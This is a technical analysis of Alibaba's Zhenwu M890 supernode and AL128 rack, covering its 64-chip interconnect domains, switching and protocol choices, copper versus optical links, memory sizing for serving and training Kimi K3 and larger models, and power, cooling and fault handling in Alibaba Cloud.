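Since the launch, Alibaba has consistently used the smaller number, 64. It presented the M890 supernode at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, and *阿里云发布灵骏真武M890超节点，支持64卡互联与十万亿参数MoE推理* (钟, 2026) described it as 64 chips with non-blocking links. The rented Lingjun instance also has 64 chips.

The size of the rented unit proves little by itself, because a cloud company can rent out part of a larger domain. Alibaba's description of the switch is better evidence. Global Times' *China's first supernode for 2t-parameter models enters service in Ulanqab*, which carried a company statement, reports that ICN Switch 1.0 expanded the scale-up network from 16 chips to 64. If the switch connected 128 chips at full speed, Alibaba would have had good reason to advertise that number.

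陈 and 李, writing a week after the May launch, also describe the M890 rack as having two 64-chip domains and leave the 128-chip domain for later. But they took the layout from Alibaba Cloud's earlier account, so their description is not independent evidence about the new version.

The reports that call the AL128 a single computer can still be true in a looser sense, because software can manage 128 chips as one pool and run one job on all of them whether the data crosses one network or two. 陳's statement that the chips "logically" count as one node fits this reading. TrendForce does not describe any wiring that would support a stronger reading.

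It is unclear whether the two halves of the M890 version have any direct link besides the scale-out network. Alibaba Cloud wrote in 2025 that the upper and lower domains can be connected to each other, but that this requires 128-port switch chips. None of the launch texts or later product reports mentions such a link. Xu and colleagues, two of whom work at Alibaba, wrote in a November 2026 survey that public documentation of T-Head's ICN links is limited and that the layout of the links depends on the implementation. They treat both one-level and two-level switching as possible in principle but undocumented.

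If the M890 sends at 800 GB/s and the switch figure also covers one direction, 64 chips use all the capacity of 16 switch chips. Direct links to the other half of the system would then require more switch chips or take bandwidth from traffic within each half. If the M890 sends at only 400 GB/s, the same 16 switch chips have half their capacity to spare. Engineers could use it to connect each upper switch chip to one in the lower half, with enough bandwidth for every chip to send across at full speed. But the data would then pass through two switch chips, which would break Alibaba Cloud's rule of single-stage switching.

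A customer with access to a full rack could test whether all 128 chips share the fast network by having the 64 chips in the upper half send data to the lower half at the same time. Testing a single pair would not be enough, because it could get full speed over links that 64 pairs would overload. A result of 50 to 100 GB/s per chip would suggest that the traffic uses the scale-out network. A result close to the speed within one half would mean that the whole rack can work as one fast group. Anything in between would suggest that the halves have direct links with less capacity.

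## Choosing the switches, the protocol and the cables

The two halves of the rack are separate because Alibaba Cloud's engineers allow only one switching stage between any two chips. They could have added a second stage, as Huawei did. They also had to choose between copper and optical fibre, and choose a protocol for the links (the rules for packing data, addressing it and recovering from errors).

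### One switching stage or two

In a two-stage network, each AI chip plugs into lower-level switches, called leaves, and upper-level switches, called spines, connect the leaves. Data for a chip on another leaf passes through three switch chips instead of one. Alibaba Cloud calls this layout "of little significance" for inference, because the extra switches add delay, which matters to people waiting for an answer.

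Alibaba's own delay figure gives a rough upper limit on the extra delay from two more switches. If a trip between two M890s takes less than 150 nanoseconds, as 钟 reported in August, the two switches should add less than 300 nanoseconds, plus about five for each metre of cable, as long as no queues form. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, each with a dispatch and a combine step, so each token makes 188 crossings. Together they add at most 56 microseconds, or about half a percent of a 10-millisecond target.

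A second switch stage could slow tensor parallelism more. Llama 3.1 405B needs 252 exchanges per token, and if eight chips pass partial sums around a ring, each exchange takes 14 successive steps. At an extra 300 nanoseconds per step, the second stage would add about 1.1 milliseconds per token. But an operator can place those eight chips under the same leaf switches, so their data still passes through only one switch.

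Delay is therefore a fairly weak reason to reject a second stage, and the extra hardware is a better one. With 64-port switch chips and 16 links per AI chip, a two-stage network that joins 128 chips at full speed needs 96 switch chips, but the rack only has room for 32. Traffic can also collide between the stages. Xu and colleagues explain that larger, layered networks need more elaborate routing, congestion control and failure handling. In a single-stage network, an AI chip only has to choose which of its links to use, and the system can turn off a broken link and use the others.

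A single stage limits the size of the domain. Alibaba Cloud's server engineers thought 64 to 128 chips would be enough for most inference over the next three years, and 32 for video generation. The company's network team wanted more, and argued for a 512-chip design, UPN512 (UPN is short for Ultra Performance Network), in a 2025 white paper, *UPN512技术架构白皮书v1.0*. The team points out that the number of experts per layer has grown from 8 in the early open model Mixtral to 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi K2, and argues that spreading experts over more chips makes computation more efficient. But the number of experts does not by itself show that a larger domain is needed, since 64 chips could hold Kimi K2's experts at six per chip in each layer.

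UPN512 is also a single-stage design, according to the white paper, although Xu and colleagues class it as two-stage. It uses 512-port Ethernet switches. Broadcom (2026), which sells Ethernet switch chips, says single-stage domains can have 128, 256, 512 or more chips. So a buyer who wants a larger domain may not need a second stage, but does need different switches from those in the AL128.

The network team also objected to tightly coupled designs in general because a single failed switch node could paralyse a whole system. Dennis Cai, who leads network development at Alibaba Cloud, presented UPN in August 2025 as a way to prevent this, according to SONiC Foundation's *SONiC AI Summit 2025 Recap* (2025). In the AL128's published layout, each switch node carries an eighth of every chip's links, so losing one should leave seven eighths of the bandwidth, provided that T-Head's software can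 keep a job running while it reroutes the traffic.

### What the 150 nanoseconds leave out

The figure of under 150 nanoseconds is more precise than Alibaba's launch claim of a delay at the "hundred-nanosecond" level. Xu and colleagues cite the May announcement for a delay "on the order of hundreds of nanoseconds". Either reading could be right, because the Chinese phrase can mean one hundred nanoseconds or several hundred.

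钟's reports do not say whether the 150 nanoseconds cover one direction or a round trip, whether they include fetching data from the other chip's memory, or how busy the network was. The figure most likely describes one small message on an idle network.

A real exchange takes longer. Xu and colleagues estimate its duration as

time ≈ number of successive steps × fixed delay per step + data sent ÷ bandwidth

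The fixed delay includes starting the operation, processing at both ends, the trip through the switch and waiting for the other chips. The budget for one exchange during decode is 4 to 10 microseconds, and a single 150-nanosecond trip through the switch uses only 1.5% to 4% of that. Slow software could easily use up the rest.

For large transfers, bandwidth matters far more. At 800 GB/s, a chip sends 120 kilobytes in 150 nanoseconds. The 117.4 MB exchange in the DeepSeek-V3 example takes about a thousand times as long.

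Queues can form even on a non-blocking network, because several chips may send to the same receiver. If eight chips each send 100 kilobytes to one chip at once, the receiver needs a microsecond to receive the data. This is likely when many tokens need the same popular expert. A more useful figure for a buyer would be the time for a complete exchange among 64 busy chips, including the slowest ones.

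### Reading and writing another chip's memory

On an ordinary cluster network, software prepares a message, a network card wraps it in packets with several layers of addresses, and another card unwraps it. The AL128's links use a memory-style protocol instead, which lets a program on one chip use an address that belongs to another. Suppose a program on chip 5 reads a number stored on chip 40:

1. Chip 5's hardware recognises that the address belongs to chip 40 and sends a short request.
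2. A switch forwards the request.
3. Chip 40's hardware fetches the number and sends it back, without involving the program that is running there.
4. The program on chip 5 carries on with the number.

Work on chip 5 that depends on the number has to wait until step 4. A write is easier, because chip 5 can usually continue as soon as it has sent the data. For large blocks, chips typically use copying engines that work in the background.

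Programmers need to know the order in which writes arrive, so a protocol needs clear rules about it. A chip may write a block of results to another chip and then a marker that means "ready". If the marker arrives before the results, the receiver will compute with old data.

Many of these protocols divide data into small, fixed-size units called flits. Fixed sizes simplify the hardware, but a half-empty flit wastes bandwidth. UALink, the open standard that the rack supports, uses 640-byte flits. Xu and colleagues calculate that a single 256-byte transfer fills only 40% of a flit, while the same transfer is about 77% efficient in RoCE, a common protocol for AI clusters on Ethernet. When two such transfers share a flit, UALink's efficiency rises to 80%. The claimed efficiency of these links therefore depends on a steady flow of transfers that can be packed together.

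Credit-based flow control prevents units from being lost because a receiver's buffer is full. The receiver grants the sender credits for its free buffer space, each unit sent uses some of them, and a sender without credits has to wait. If noise corrupts a unit on a link, the device that sent it over that link resends it, which is faster than resending it from the original chip.

### Alibaba in both protocol camps

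ALink is Alibaba Cloud's name for the non-Ethernet links and switches in the rack design. It seems to be an umbrella term more than a single protocol, since Alibaba Cloud presents UALink and several chipmakers' own protocols as options for an ALink system.

An industry consortium controls UALink, and Alibaba Cloud has a seat on its board. Kong, speaking for the company in *Innovating AI Infrastructures with UALink*, says it joined to shape these links from a cloud provider's point of view and to work with other leading firms on a protocol designed for AI chips. Kong lists direct memory access, low delay, and a simple controller that uses little chip area and power as technical advantages. The standard allows up to 1,024 AI chips in a domain. It also rules out links between switches, according to Xu and colleagues, so a UALink network can have only one switching stage.

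The M890, however, uses ICN, T-Head's own protocol. Xu and colleagues surveyed eleven families of interconnects, including ICN, and could establish less about it than about most of the others. They confirm that T-Head has released a product and that ICN gives chips access to one another's memory. They also list its parts: the interfaces on the Zhenwu chips, the links, ICN Switch 1.0 and a communication library called PCCL. But T-Head has not published how chip instructions translate into ICN operations or the order in which writes become visible, and the survey's comparison of protocol features covers only the other ten families. An outsider therefore cannot check whether ICN uses fixed-size units or credits, although Alibaba Cloud describes both as standard for links of this kind.

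The rival camp builds fast links from Ethernet, the family of standards behind most data-centre networks. Its main attraction is that many companies already make Ethernet switches. One of the camp's protocols in China is ETH+, developed by a consortium that Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology founded. Dennis Cai chairs the consortium, and T-Head was a member by the time version 1.0 came out in September 2024, according to 环球网's *国内首个高通量以太网协议出炉 可提升智算网络30%性能*. Version 1.0 covered the scale-out network. Version 1.1 extended ETH+ to links within a domain, as 林 reported in 2025, and UPN512 uses it.

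Alibaba Cloud is therefore criticising its own protocol when its account of the AL128 names ETH+ among the designs that have abandoned Ethernet's format and are "no longer Ethernet protocols", whatever their makers call them. The criticism is partly fair. ETH+ replaces Ethernet's usual addresses with its own short identifiers, and Xu and colleagues describe such protocols as derived from Ethernet but not necessarily compatible with it. But the consortium presented version 1.0 as suitable for mixed deployment with standard Ethernet.

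The camps' designs differ less than their rhetoric suggests. Most of the Ethernet-based designs have also adopted credits and local resending. Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure's *How Alibaba’s UPN512 Redefines AI Scale‑Up Networking with Optical Interconnects* lists direct memory reads and writes among UPN512's functions, along with messages and a special mode for blocks of 1 to 100 kilobytes. Neither camp has published a test of the two approaches on the same AI chips.

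For a buyer, the bigger difference is dependence on one supplier, because an M890 system needs T-Head's chips, switches and communication library. An open protocol would at least let switch makers compete, but it might not let customers combine different AI chips in one domain. Cai told 林 that combining them was possible in theory but so costly that nobody would really do it.

### Copper inside the rack

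Orthogonal connectors join the chip nodes and switch nodes where they cross, so no cables are needed between them. The shorter paths weaken the signal less, and technicians don't have to work around bundles of cable. According to Alibaba Cloud, technicians can replace a single node in minutes, while repairing a whole rack would take hours.

The arrangement also confines the domain to the cabinet, because a switch board cannot touch a chip board in the next one. Longer copper links do not help much. Xu and colleagues note that ordinary copper cable running at 200 Gb/s per lane (one electrical signal path) cannot cover typical distances between racks without extra chips to refresh the signal.

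Optical fibre reaches further than copper, but it costs more and uses more power. Nvidia estimated in 2024 that optical modules would have needed 20 kilowatts just to drive the fast links in its own rack, according to *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025). Conventional optical links also fail about six times as often as copper ones, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *How xPU Scale‑Up Networks Are Redefining AI Training Efficiency*, which summarises the case for UPN512.

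According to the same summary, copper costs about half as much as optics, including the switches, for domains of up to 64 to 128 chips. Above 128, a single stage with optical links is cheaper than a mixture of copper and optics. By this estimate, 128 chips is roughly the largest domain for which copper makes economic sense. The estimate supports the choice of copper for the AL128, even though it comes from the promoters of an optical design.

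In 2025, Alibaba Cloud expected to move to optics once domains reached 256 chips, lanes ran at 448 Gb/s, and optical links cost about as much as cables. The published rack design uses lanes of 112 or 224 Gb/s, and the M890's domain has 64 chips.

In *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, Huawei's Liao Heng (2026) argues for moving to optical links sooner. Floor space is cheap and chips are expensive, so Liao thinks a designer should spread chips over more racks and connect them optically instead of struggling to cool a packed cabinet. Alibaba Cloud lends this some support by acknowledging that a rack of 128 chips is already close to the limits of power, cooling and space.

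Both companies favour near-packaged optics, in which the converters between electrical and optical signals sit on the circuit board beside the chip. Liao puts the signal loss of a fully electrical path at more than 20 decibels and calculates that near-packaged optics cut it by 9 to 11 decibels. Building the converters into the chip's package would cut only another 3 decibels and cost much more. Separate converters are also easier to replace when they fail.

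Delay is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure says the newer types of optics add about 110 nanoseconds less delay than conventional modules, which process the signal digitally. For comparison, Alibaba quotes 150 nanoseconds for a complete trip between M890s.

### A thousand chips on optical links

Alibaba Cloud announced its move to optics on 22 September 2026, a year after it set out those conditions. Wu Jiesheng, the head of its elastic computing business, described a next generation of Panjiu servers and Lingjun supernodes with all-optical links and scale-up domains of about a thousand chips, IT168 reported. Alibaba's own optical technology is called SNPO, which suggests a form of near-packaged optics. The report gives no launch date.

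Wu also mentioned a bandwidth of 200 petabits per second, a delay of 6 microseconds and clusters of up to 500,000 chips. It would be easy to read the first two figures as properties of the thousand-chip domain, but they probably describe the whole cluster:

200 Pb/s ÷ 500,000 chips = 400 Gb/s per chip

This is the speed of an ordinary network card. If a thousand chips shared the same bandwidth, each would get 200 Tb/s, about 31 times the M890's link speed. The 6-microsecond delay also fits a cluster network better than a fast domain. So Alibaba Cloud has given the size of the new domain, but probably not its speed or delay.

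IT168 does not name the AI chip for these servers. The obvious candidate is the M890's successor, the Zhenwu V900, which Alibaba plans to mass-produce in the first quarter of 2027. If its links became three times as fast, as Alibaba claims the chip as a whole will, each chip would need 19.2 Tb/s. The existing copper rack could carry that with 224 Gb/s lanes, though not with 112 Gb/s lanes, so the V900 alone would not force Alibaba to abandon the AL128 design.

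The announcement weakens Alibaba Cloud's earlier argument for 128 chips. In 2025, the company judged that about 128 chips suited models with 10 trillion parameters, and that only models above 100 trillion would need 256 to 512. By that reasoning, the models it now plans, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, do not need a thousand chips in one domain.

A change of purpose may explain part of the jump. The 2025 argument was mainly about inference, whereas Wu connected the new systems with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help develop their successors. That work includes a lot of training. The network team had already proposed all-optical domains of about a thousand chips in its white paper, and its view may also have prevailed. Either way, 128 looks more like the number of chips Alibaba could fit into one copper-wired cabinet than a size that large models require.

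Alibaba Cloud may still prefer a single switching stage after the change. Connecting a thousand chips at full speed in one stage would require switches with about a thousand ports, and UPN512's designers planned for such a network. With smaller switches, Alibaba Cloud would need the second stage it rejected for the AL128.

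## Sizing a model for the system

A model fits on a group of chips if their memory can hold its weights and its working data together. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the smallest number of chips:

chips needed = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ (usable share × memory per chip)

The result is rounded up. "Parameters" means all the model's parameters, including those in experts that the current token does not use. Working memory covers the KV cache, temporary results and communication buffers. The usable share is below 1 because system software reserves some memory, some is wasted in gaps between blocks of data, and operators keep a safety margin. Xu and colleagues report typical settings of 0.8 to 0.9, though vLLM's launch recipe for serving the Kimi K3 model sets 0.95.

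With the usable fraction of memory set at 0.85, each M890 has 122.4 GB available out of 144 GB. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2,000 GB, which would nearly fill 14 M890s if all their memory were usable. At 122.4 GB per chip, an operator would need 17.

### Kimi K3 on 144 GB chips

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient test case because its weights are public and Alibaba Cloud runs it on M890s. Moonshot distributes it in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which every 32 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor. The factor adds a quarter of a bit per number, so each parameter takes 4.25 bits:

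2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,488 GB

1,488 ÷ 122.4 ≈ 12.2, so 13 chips

The same calculation for other precisions, and for a model of 10 trillion parameters, gives these minimums for the weights alone:

| Precision | Kimi K3, weights | M890s needed | 10 trillion parameters, weights | M890s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit with scaling factors | 1,488 GB | 13 | 5,313 GB | 44 |
| 8-bit | 2,800 GB | 23 | 10,000 GB | 82 |
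| 16-bit | 5,600 GB | 46 | 20,000 GB | 164 |

The real files are slightly bigger than the estimate, at about 1.56 TB according to DigitalOcean, a cloud company that serves the model. They are bigger because Moonshot compresses only the experts. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page of specifications and benchmarks, lists 92 layers with 896 experts each, and each expert works with vectors of 3,584 and 3,072 numbers. Each expert has three tables with those dimensions, so the experts account for 2.72 trillion parameters, or 1,446 GB. The other 57 billion or so parameters stay at 16 bits and add about 115 GB. Most of them belong to attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The total is 1,561 GB, which still needs 13 chips.

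A deployment would not use exactly 13 chips, because 896 experts do not divide evenly by 13. With 16 chips, each would hold 56 experts per layer, leaving about 400 GB in total for everything else. A full domain of 64 chips would leave about 6,270 GB, nearly sixteen times as much with four times as many chips.

The previous generation could not hold the model in one domain. Its 16 Zhenwu 810E chips have 96 GB each, or 1,536 GB in total, of which about 1,306 GB is usable. The real weights would not fit even in the full 1,536 GB. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes the same problem on a server with eight Nvidia B200s, which also has 1,536 GB. An operator could split the layers between two groups of 810Es, but running models of this size inside one fast network required the expansion from 16 chips to 64.

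### A million-token conversation

Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens of context, and its designers took unusual steps to keep the cache small. Only 24 of its 93 layers keep an entry for every token. Each entry is a compressed row of 576 numbers, which at two bytes per number makes

24 × 576 × 2 bytes = 27,648 bytes per token.

The other 69 layers each keep a table of fixed size and overwrite it with every token. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a technical account by LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, gives the size as 64 kilobytes for each layer and attention head. With 96 heads per layer, the tables take up about 434 MB per conversation, whatever its length. In conversations shorter than about 16,000 tokens, this fixed part is larger than the growing part.

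A conversation of a million tokens therefore takes up 27.6 GB plus 0.4 GB, or about 28 GB. SGLang's *Kimi K3* estimates that the growing part alone would be about 105 GB if all 93 layers worked like the 24. Another model may need a different amount of memory, depending on its design.

Several chips may also hold copies of the same cache. Suppose an operator runs Kimi K3 on 64 M890s, with the experts spread over all of them and the rest of the model split within groups of eight. Each chip then holds 22.6 GB of experts and 14.3 GB of other weights, leaving 85.5 GB. Ordinary tensor parallelism divides attention by heads, but in Kimi K3 all the heads share the same compressed rows, so each of the eight chips needs a full copy. Each conversation therefore takes 27.7 GB on every chip in its group, so a group can hold three conversations and the whole 64-chip domain can hold 24.

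SGLang can avoid this with decode context parallelism. The first chip stores tokens 1, 9, 17 and so on, and the second stores 2, 10, 18 and so on. Each chip computes attention for its own tokens, then the group merges the results. The merge is exact and requires one exchange in each of the 24 layers concerned. Each chip now needs only 3.5 GB per conversation, so a group can hold 24 conversations and the domain can hold 192. LMSYS measured nearly the full eightfold gain on eight Nvidia chips, where capacity rose from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens.

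Copying the weights can also use up memory. Some operators give each chip its own conversations and a full copy of the attention weights, which avoids splitting the cache. For Kimi K3 these weights take up 72 GB per chip, well over half of an M890's usable memory. Copying everything except the experts would take up 115 GB per chip, leaving too little room for the experts.

### Ten trillion parameters on 64 chips

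In August 2026, Alibaba said its 64-chip Lingjun M890 instance was designed to run MoE models of up to 10 trillion parameters, according to Global Times. If 85% of the instance's 9,216 GB of memory is usable, that leaves about 7,834 GB.

At 4.25 bits per parameter, the weights take 5,313 GB and leave about 2.5 TB of memory free. At 8 bits they take 10,000 GB, which exceeds the chips' total specified memory. So the claim is correct for 4-bit models but not 8-bit ones. Alibaba mentions support for both precisions but doesn't specify which one the limit refers to.

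The 2.5 TB is an optimistic figure, because it assumes that the operator compresses everything to 4 bits and stores it once. A more realistic case is a Kimi K3 scaled up to 10 trillion parameters, with the same 2% or so at 16 bits. Its weights would take 5.6 TB. In the groups of eight that suit Kimi K3, each chip would need 81 GB for experts and 52 GB for other weights, which is more than 122.4 GB. The operator would have to split the other weights over at least sixteen chips:

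| | Kimi K3, groups of 8 | Scaled-up model, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, per chip | 22.6 GB | 81.3 GB |
| Other weights, per chip | 14.3 GB | 25.8 GB |
| Left for caches, per chip | 85.5 GB | 15.3 GB |
| Million-token conversations on 64 chips | 192 | 32 |

Both conversation counts depend on the operator dividing each cache among the chips of a group, and they leave out the memory needed for temporary results. The figure of 32 also depends on the bigger model's cache being no larger than Kimi K3's, which is unlikely if the model has more layers. But its designers might put a larger share of the parameters into experts, which would leave more room. Either way, the model fits, with space for a few dozen very long conversations at best.

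Alibaba has not shown a 10-trillion-parameter model running on the system. The largest models it names on the instance are Kimi K3 and its own Qwen3.8 Max, which 钟 describes only as having more than 2 trillion parameters. "Up to 10 trillion" is therefore a calculated limit. It is about three and a half times the size of the largest model the system has run, counting only models with a published parameter count.

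Alibaba Cloud's server designers had earlier paired models of 10 trillion parameters with domains of about 128 chips, possibly because of memory. With 128 M890s in one domain, the 4-bit weights would leave 10.4 TB free, instead of 2.5 TB with 64, and the 8-bit weights would leave 5.7 TB. The designers' pairing leaves ample memory, whereas the model in the August claim is close to the largest that 64 chips can usefully hold.

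### What each token sends between chips

Once the experts are on different chips, every token causes traffic. Kimi K3 selects 16 experts per token, and before sending a token to them it compresses the token's row from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. At two bytes per number, one layer sends

16 × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 115 KB

to the experts and about the same back. Over 92 layers, that makes 21.1 MB for each token. This assumes that all the selected experts are on other chips, which is nearly true when the experts are spread over 64. Sending the outgoing rows at 8 bits would reduce the total to about 16 MB.

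According to SGLang, the compression halves the traffic to the experts. A layer of Kimi K3 therefore sends exactly as much data per token as a layer of DeepSeek-V3, which uses eight experts and full-length rows.

For a single token, an 800 GB/s link carries 21.1 MB in 26 microseconds. But an efficient system handles many tokens at once. If each expert should receive about 128 tokens per step, Kimi K3 needs 7,168 conversations in progress, or 112 per chip on 64 chips. Each chip then sends about 2.4 GB for every step of decode. The times below count bandwidth only:

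| Network | Transfer time per decode step |
|---|---|
| Fast network, 800 GB/s in each direction | 3 ms |
| Fast network, if 800 GB/s adds both directions | 6 ms |
| Scale-out network, 50 to 100 GB/s | 24 to 47 ms |

If the target is 10 to 25 milliseconds per token, the fast network leaves time for computation even under the less favourable reading of Alibaba's figure. The scale-out network would take nearly all of that time or more, unless the software combined copies of a token that were going the same way.

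The gap is the same in prefill. Reading a million-token prompt causes about 21 TB of expert traffic in total. Sixty-four chips sending at 800 GB/s each can move that in 0.4 seconds, compared with 3.3 to 6.6 seconds over the scale-out network. Some of the transfer can overlap with computation, so the user would not necessarily wait that much longer.

### Training the same model

Training needs far more memory per parameter. Xu and colleagues assume 16 bytes, which in the usual arrangement consists of two for the weight, two for its current correction, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages kept by Adam, a common training method. For Kimi K3:

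2.8 trillion × 16 bytes = 44.8 TB

44,800 ÷ 122.4 ≈ 366 chips

That is about 370 M890s, which rounds up to six domains of 64, or 384 chips, and fills three AL128 racks. Only about 6 GB per chip would remain for activations, the intermediate results that training keeps until it computes the corrections. An operator would want more chips or would have to move some of the data elsewhere.

Training can require fewer than 16 bytes per parameter on the AI chips. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a version of Muon, which normally keeps one running average instead of two. That would reduce the requirement to 12 bytes per parameter and the minimum to 275 chips, or five domains. Applied Compute, which has adapted its own training system to Kimi K3, keeps only the 16-bit weights permanently on the AI chips and moves the precise copy, the averages and the corrections to the host processors' memory. By the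 same formula, the weights alone would then need 46 M890s, but the hosts would have to hold another 34 TB. Alibaba has not published how much host memory the M890 rack has.

Some forms of training need less hardware, though often still more than one domain. LMSYS trained Kimi K3 on 64 Nvidia GB300 chips with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The training program alone took up about 155 GiB (166 GB) per chip at the start. An M890 has 144 GB, so the same setup would not run on 64 of them without changes.

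Multiple domains are less of a drawback in training than in inference. With pipeline parallelism between domains, all the experts of a layer stay inside one domain, and only the results at the boundaries cross the slower network. Kimi K3 sends somewhat more data than usual across these boundaries, because its later layers also use saved summaries of earlier ones. Six domains can hold the training data structures, but training might take years. The time depends on the M890's arithmetic speed and the amount of training text.

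### Where sizing goes wrong

The chips have to hold all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's parameters, not only the 104 billion it uses for each token. A common error is to size the system by the active parameters, which take up 55 GB at 4.25 bits each and would fit on a single M890.

It is just as easy to leave out the KV cache, because its size isn't fixed like that of the model files. Thirteen M890s can hold Kimi K3's weights, but they would have only about 30 GB left. That is enough to cache one conversation of a million tokens if the chips don't store duplicate copies of the cache.

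A 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs at least 82 chips. A full AL128 rack has enough memory for it, with about 15,700 GB usable, but the published design splits the 128 chips into two domains of 64, so the model must span both. The operator could put half of the layers in each domain, so that tokens cross between domains once on the way through the model instead of in every layer.

Finally, a model can fit in memory and still be too slow to use. In a busy system, nearly every expert is used at every step, so each chip has to read all its weights from memory for each new token. For Kimi K3 on 64 chips, that is 37 GB per chip. Reading them in 25 milliseconds takes a memory speed of about 1.5 TB/s, not counting cache reads. The scaled-up model has 107 GB of weights per chip and would need 4.3 TB/s. Alibaba has not published the M890's memory speed, so the specifications don't show whether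 a model of 10 trillion parameters would answer at a comfortable pace.

Longer conversations also take more memory, so the chips can hold fewer at once and run less efficiently. If an operator runs Kimi K3 on 64 M890s with 7,168 conversations in progress, each expert receives 128 tokens per step, which is enough work, but each conversation has room for only about 12,000 tokens. If each conversation has a million tokens, the chips can hold only 192 conversations, and an expert receives three or four tokens per step. Guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together can narrow the gap, because each conversation then contributes more than one token per step.

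The model's maker and the developers of vLLM, another serving program, give similar warnings. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. It also reports that tensor parallelism gives each user quick answers but limits the room for caches, while wide expert parallelism serves more users but can slow down each one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips with fast links between them, about five times as many as the weights require. Alibaba Cloud followed that advice when it first ran the model on M890s in July, using 64 chips and supporting the full million tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里云真武超节点适配Kimi K3，国内首个跑通近3万亿参数模型* (2026).

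## Housing, connecting and renting it in Alibaba Cloud

Most organisations that use the M890 will do so through Alibaba Cloud, which installs the chips in its own data centres and sells either time on them or the output of models that run on them. The service a customer gets therefore depends on the data centre, the cluster network and the rental terms as well as the chip.

### Power and cooling

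Alibaba Cloud designed the AL128's double-width cabinet for up to 350 kilowatts (kW) of electricity. Shared power nodes feed solid metal conductors called busbars, which supply current to the other nodes, whereas ordinary servers each have their own power supplies.

Liquid cooling can remove up to 2 kW of heat from each AI chip. If all the chips in a rack of 128 reached that limit, they would draw

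128 × 2 kW = 256 kW

which leaves 94 kW of the supply for host processors, switches, network cards and conversion losses. A rack with the maximum of 144 chips would leave 62 kW. To carry 256 kW away in water that warms by 10 °C, pumps would have to push about six litres per second through the rack, so an operator cannot simply wheel an AL128 into a hall built for air-cooled servers.

These figures are the cabinet's limits, and the M890's undisclosed power draw may be much lower. At 500 watts per chip, for example, the 128 chips would need 64 kW, a quarter of what the liquid cooling could handle. An estimate of electricity costs based on the 350 kW figure could therefore be several times too high.

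The cabinet can also remove 500 kW of heat, although it can draw only 350 kW of power. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the rack would need the full 500 kW of cooling only if Alibaba Cloud raised the power supply. The company does not explain the margin, but it may be there for hotter chips later. That would fit the company's plans for its data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where it first offered M890s for rent. According to 聯合新聞網's *大陸國產算力基建加速落地 阿里雲靈駿真武M890超節點上線*, the site can take at least three generations of chips. That may not be very long, since T-Head plans to follow the M890 with one new chip in 2027 and another in 2028. Prefabricated modules make up 90% of the data centre's five main systems, which include power and cooling, and this shortens construction.

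Ulanqab's climate and energy supply suit such halls, and the city had 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, according to Global Times. Alibaba Cloud gets about 90% of its electricity at the site from green sources.

### When a part fails

Because the rack keeps processors, AI chips, switches and power supplies in separate nodes, a fault affects different things depending on where it occurs. In the published layout, the immediate losses are these:

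| Failed unit | Loss |
|---|---|
| Chip node | Four AI chips and their four network cards |
| Switch node | An eighth of the fast-network bandwidth in one half of the rack |
| Host processor node | Control of a group of AI chips, typically 8, 16 or 32 |
| Power node | Part of the shared supply |

A technician can swap a node in minutes, but the full repair takes longer because monitoring software first has to find the fault, and after the swap the serving software has to reload the model's weights and restart.

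One broken node of four chips can stop a model that runs on all 64 chips. If Kimi K3's experts are spread evenly, those four chips hold 56 of the 896 experts in each layer. Each token goes to 16 experts, so if the router used all experts equally, about two thirds of tokens would need a missing expert in any given layer, and practically every token would need one somewhere in the 92 layers. The operator therefore needs copies of the experts elsewhere or has to rearrange the model. The 896 experts cannot be divided evenly among the 60 working chips, but they can be divided among 56, with 16 on each. The model could restart on those 56 chips with less room for caches, leaving four healthy chips idle until the repair.

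The cabinet has room for 144 chips, so it could in principle hold 16 spares, eight in each half. Alibaba Cloud does not say whether it uses the space this way, or how quickly it would replace a failed node for a renter.

In training, a failure also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole training state. Frequent checkpoints limit the lost work but add traffic to the storage network.

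### Storage traffic and spare memory

Besides the two networks between AI chips, the design has a general data-centre network, which carries users' requests, web searches, training text, checkpoints and stored KV caches to and from the host processors. Each host node connects to this network through a 400 to 800 Gb/s network card.

This card limits how fast a model can start. If each host node runs one operating system, a group of 64 chips has two to eight host nodes. They could load Kimi K3's 1,561 GB of weights in 2 to 16 seconds, depending on how many nodes there are and how fast their cards are. Storage must also supply the weights at that rate. China Daily (2024) reported a throughput of 20 terabytes per second for Alibaba Cloud's file system for AI, which would be ample, though many customers may share it.

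Host processors can also hold KV caches that the AI chips do not currently need. An agent may wait minutes for another program to finish, and its cache would otherwise take up scarce memory on the chips. Alibaba Cloud describes a shared pool of around 10 terabytes that hosts reach over CXL, a standard for attaching extra memory to processors. That is enough to hold the caches of about 350 Kimi K3 conversations of a million tokens each. When the pool already held the cache a request needed, the time to first token was 82.7% shorter than with a pool reached through network cards. Alibaba has not said whether the M890 units it rents out have a CXL pool.

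### Lingjun and HPN 8.0

The Lingjun platform combines chips, storage and networks into clusters that customers can rent. HPN (high-performance network) connects the chips in a cluster.

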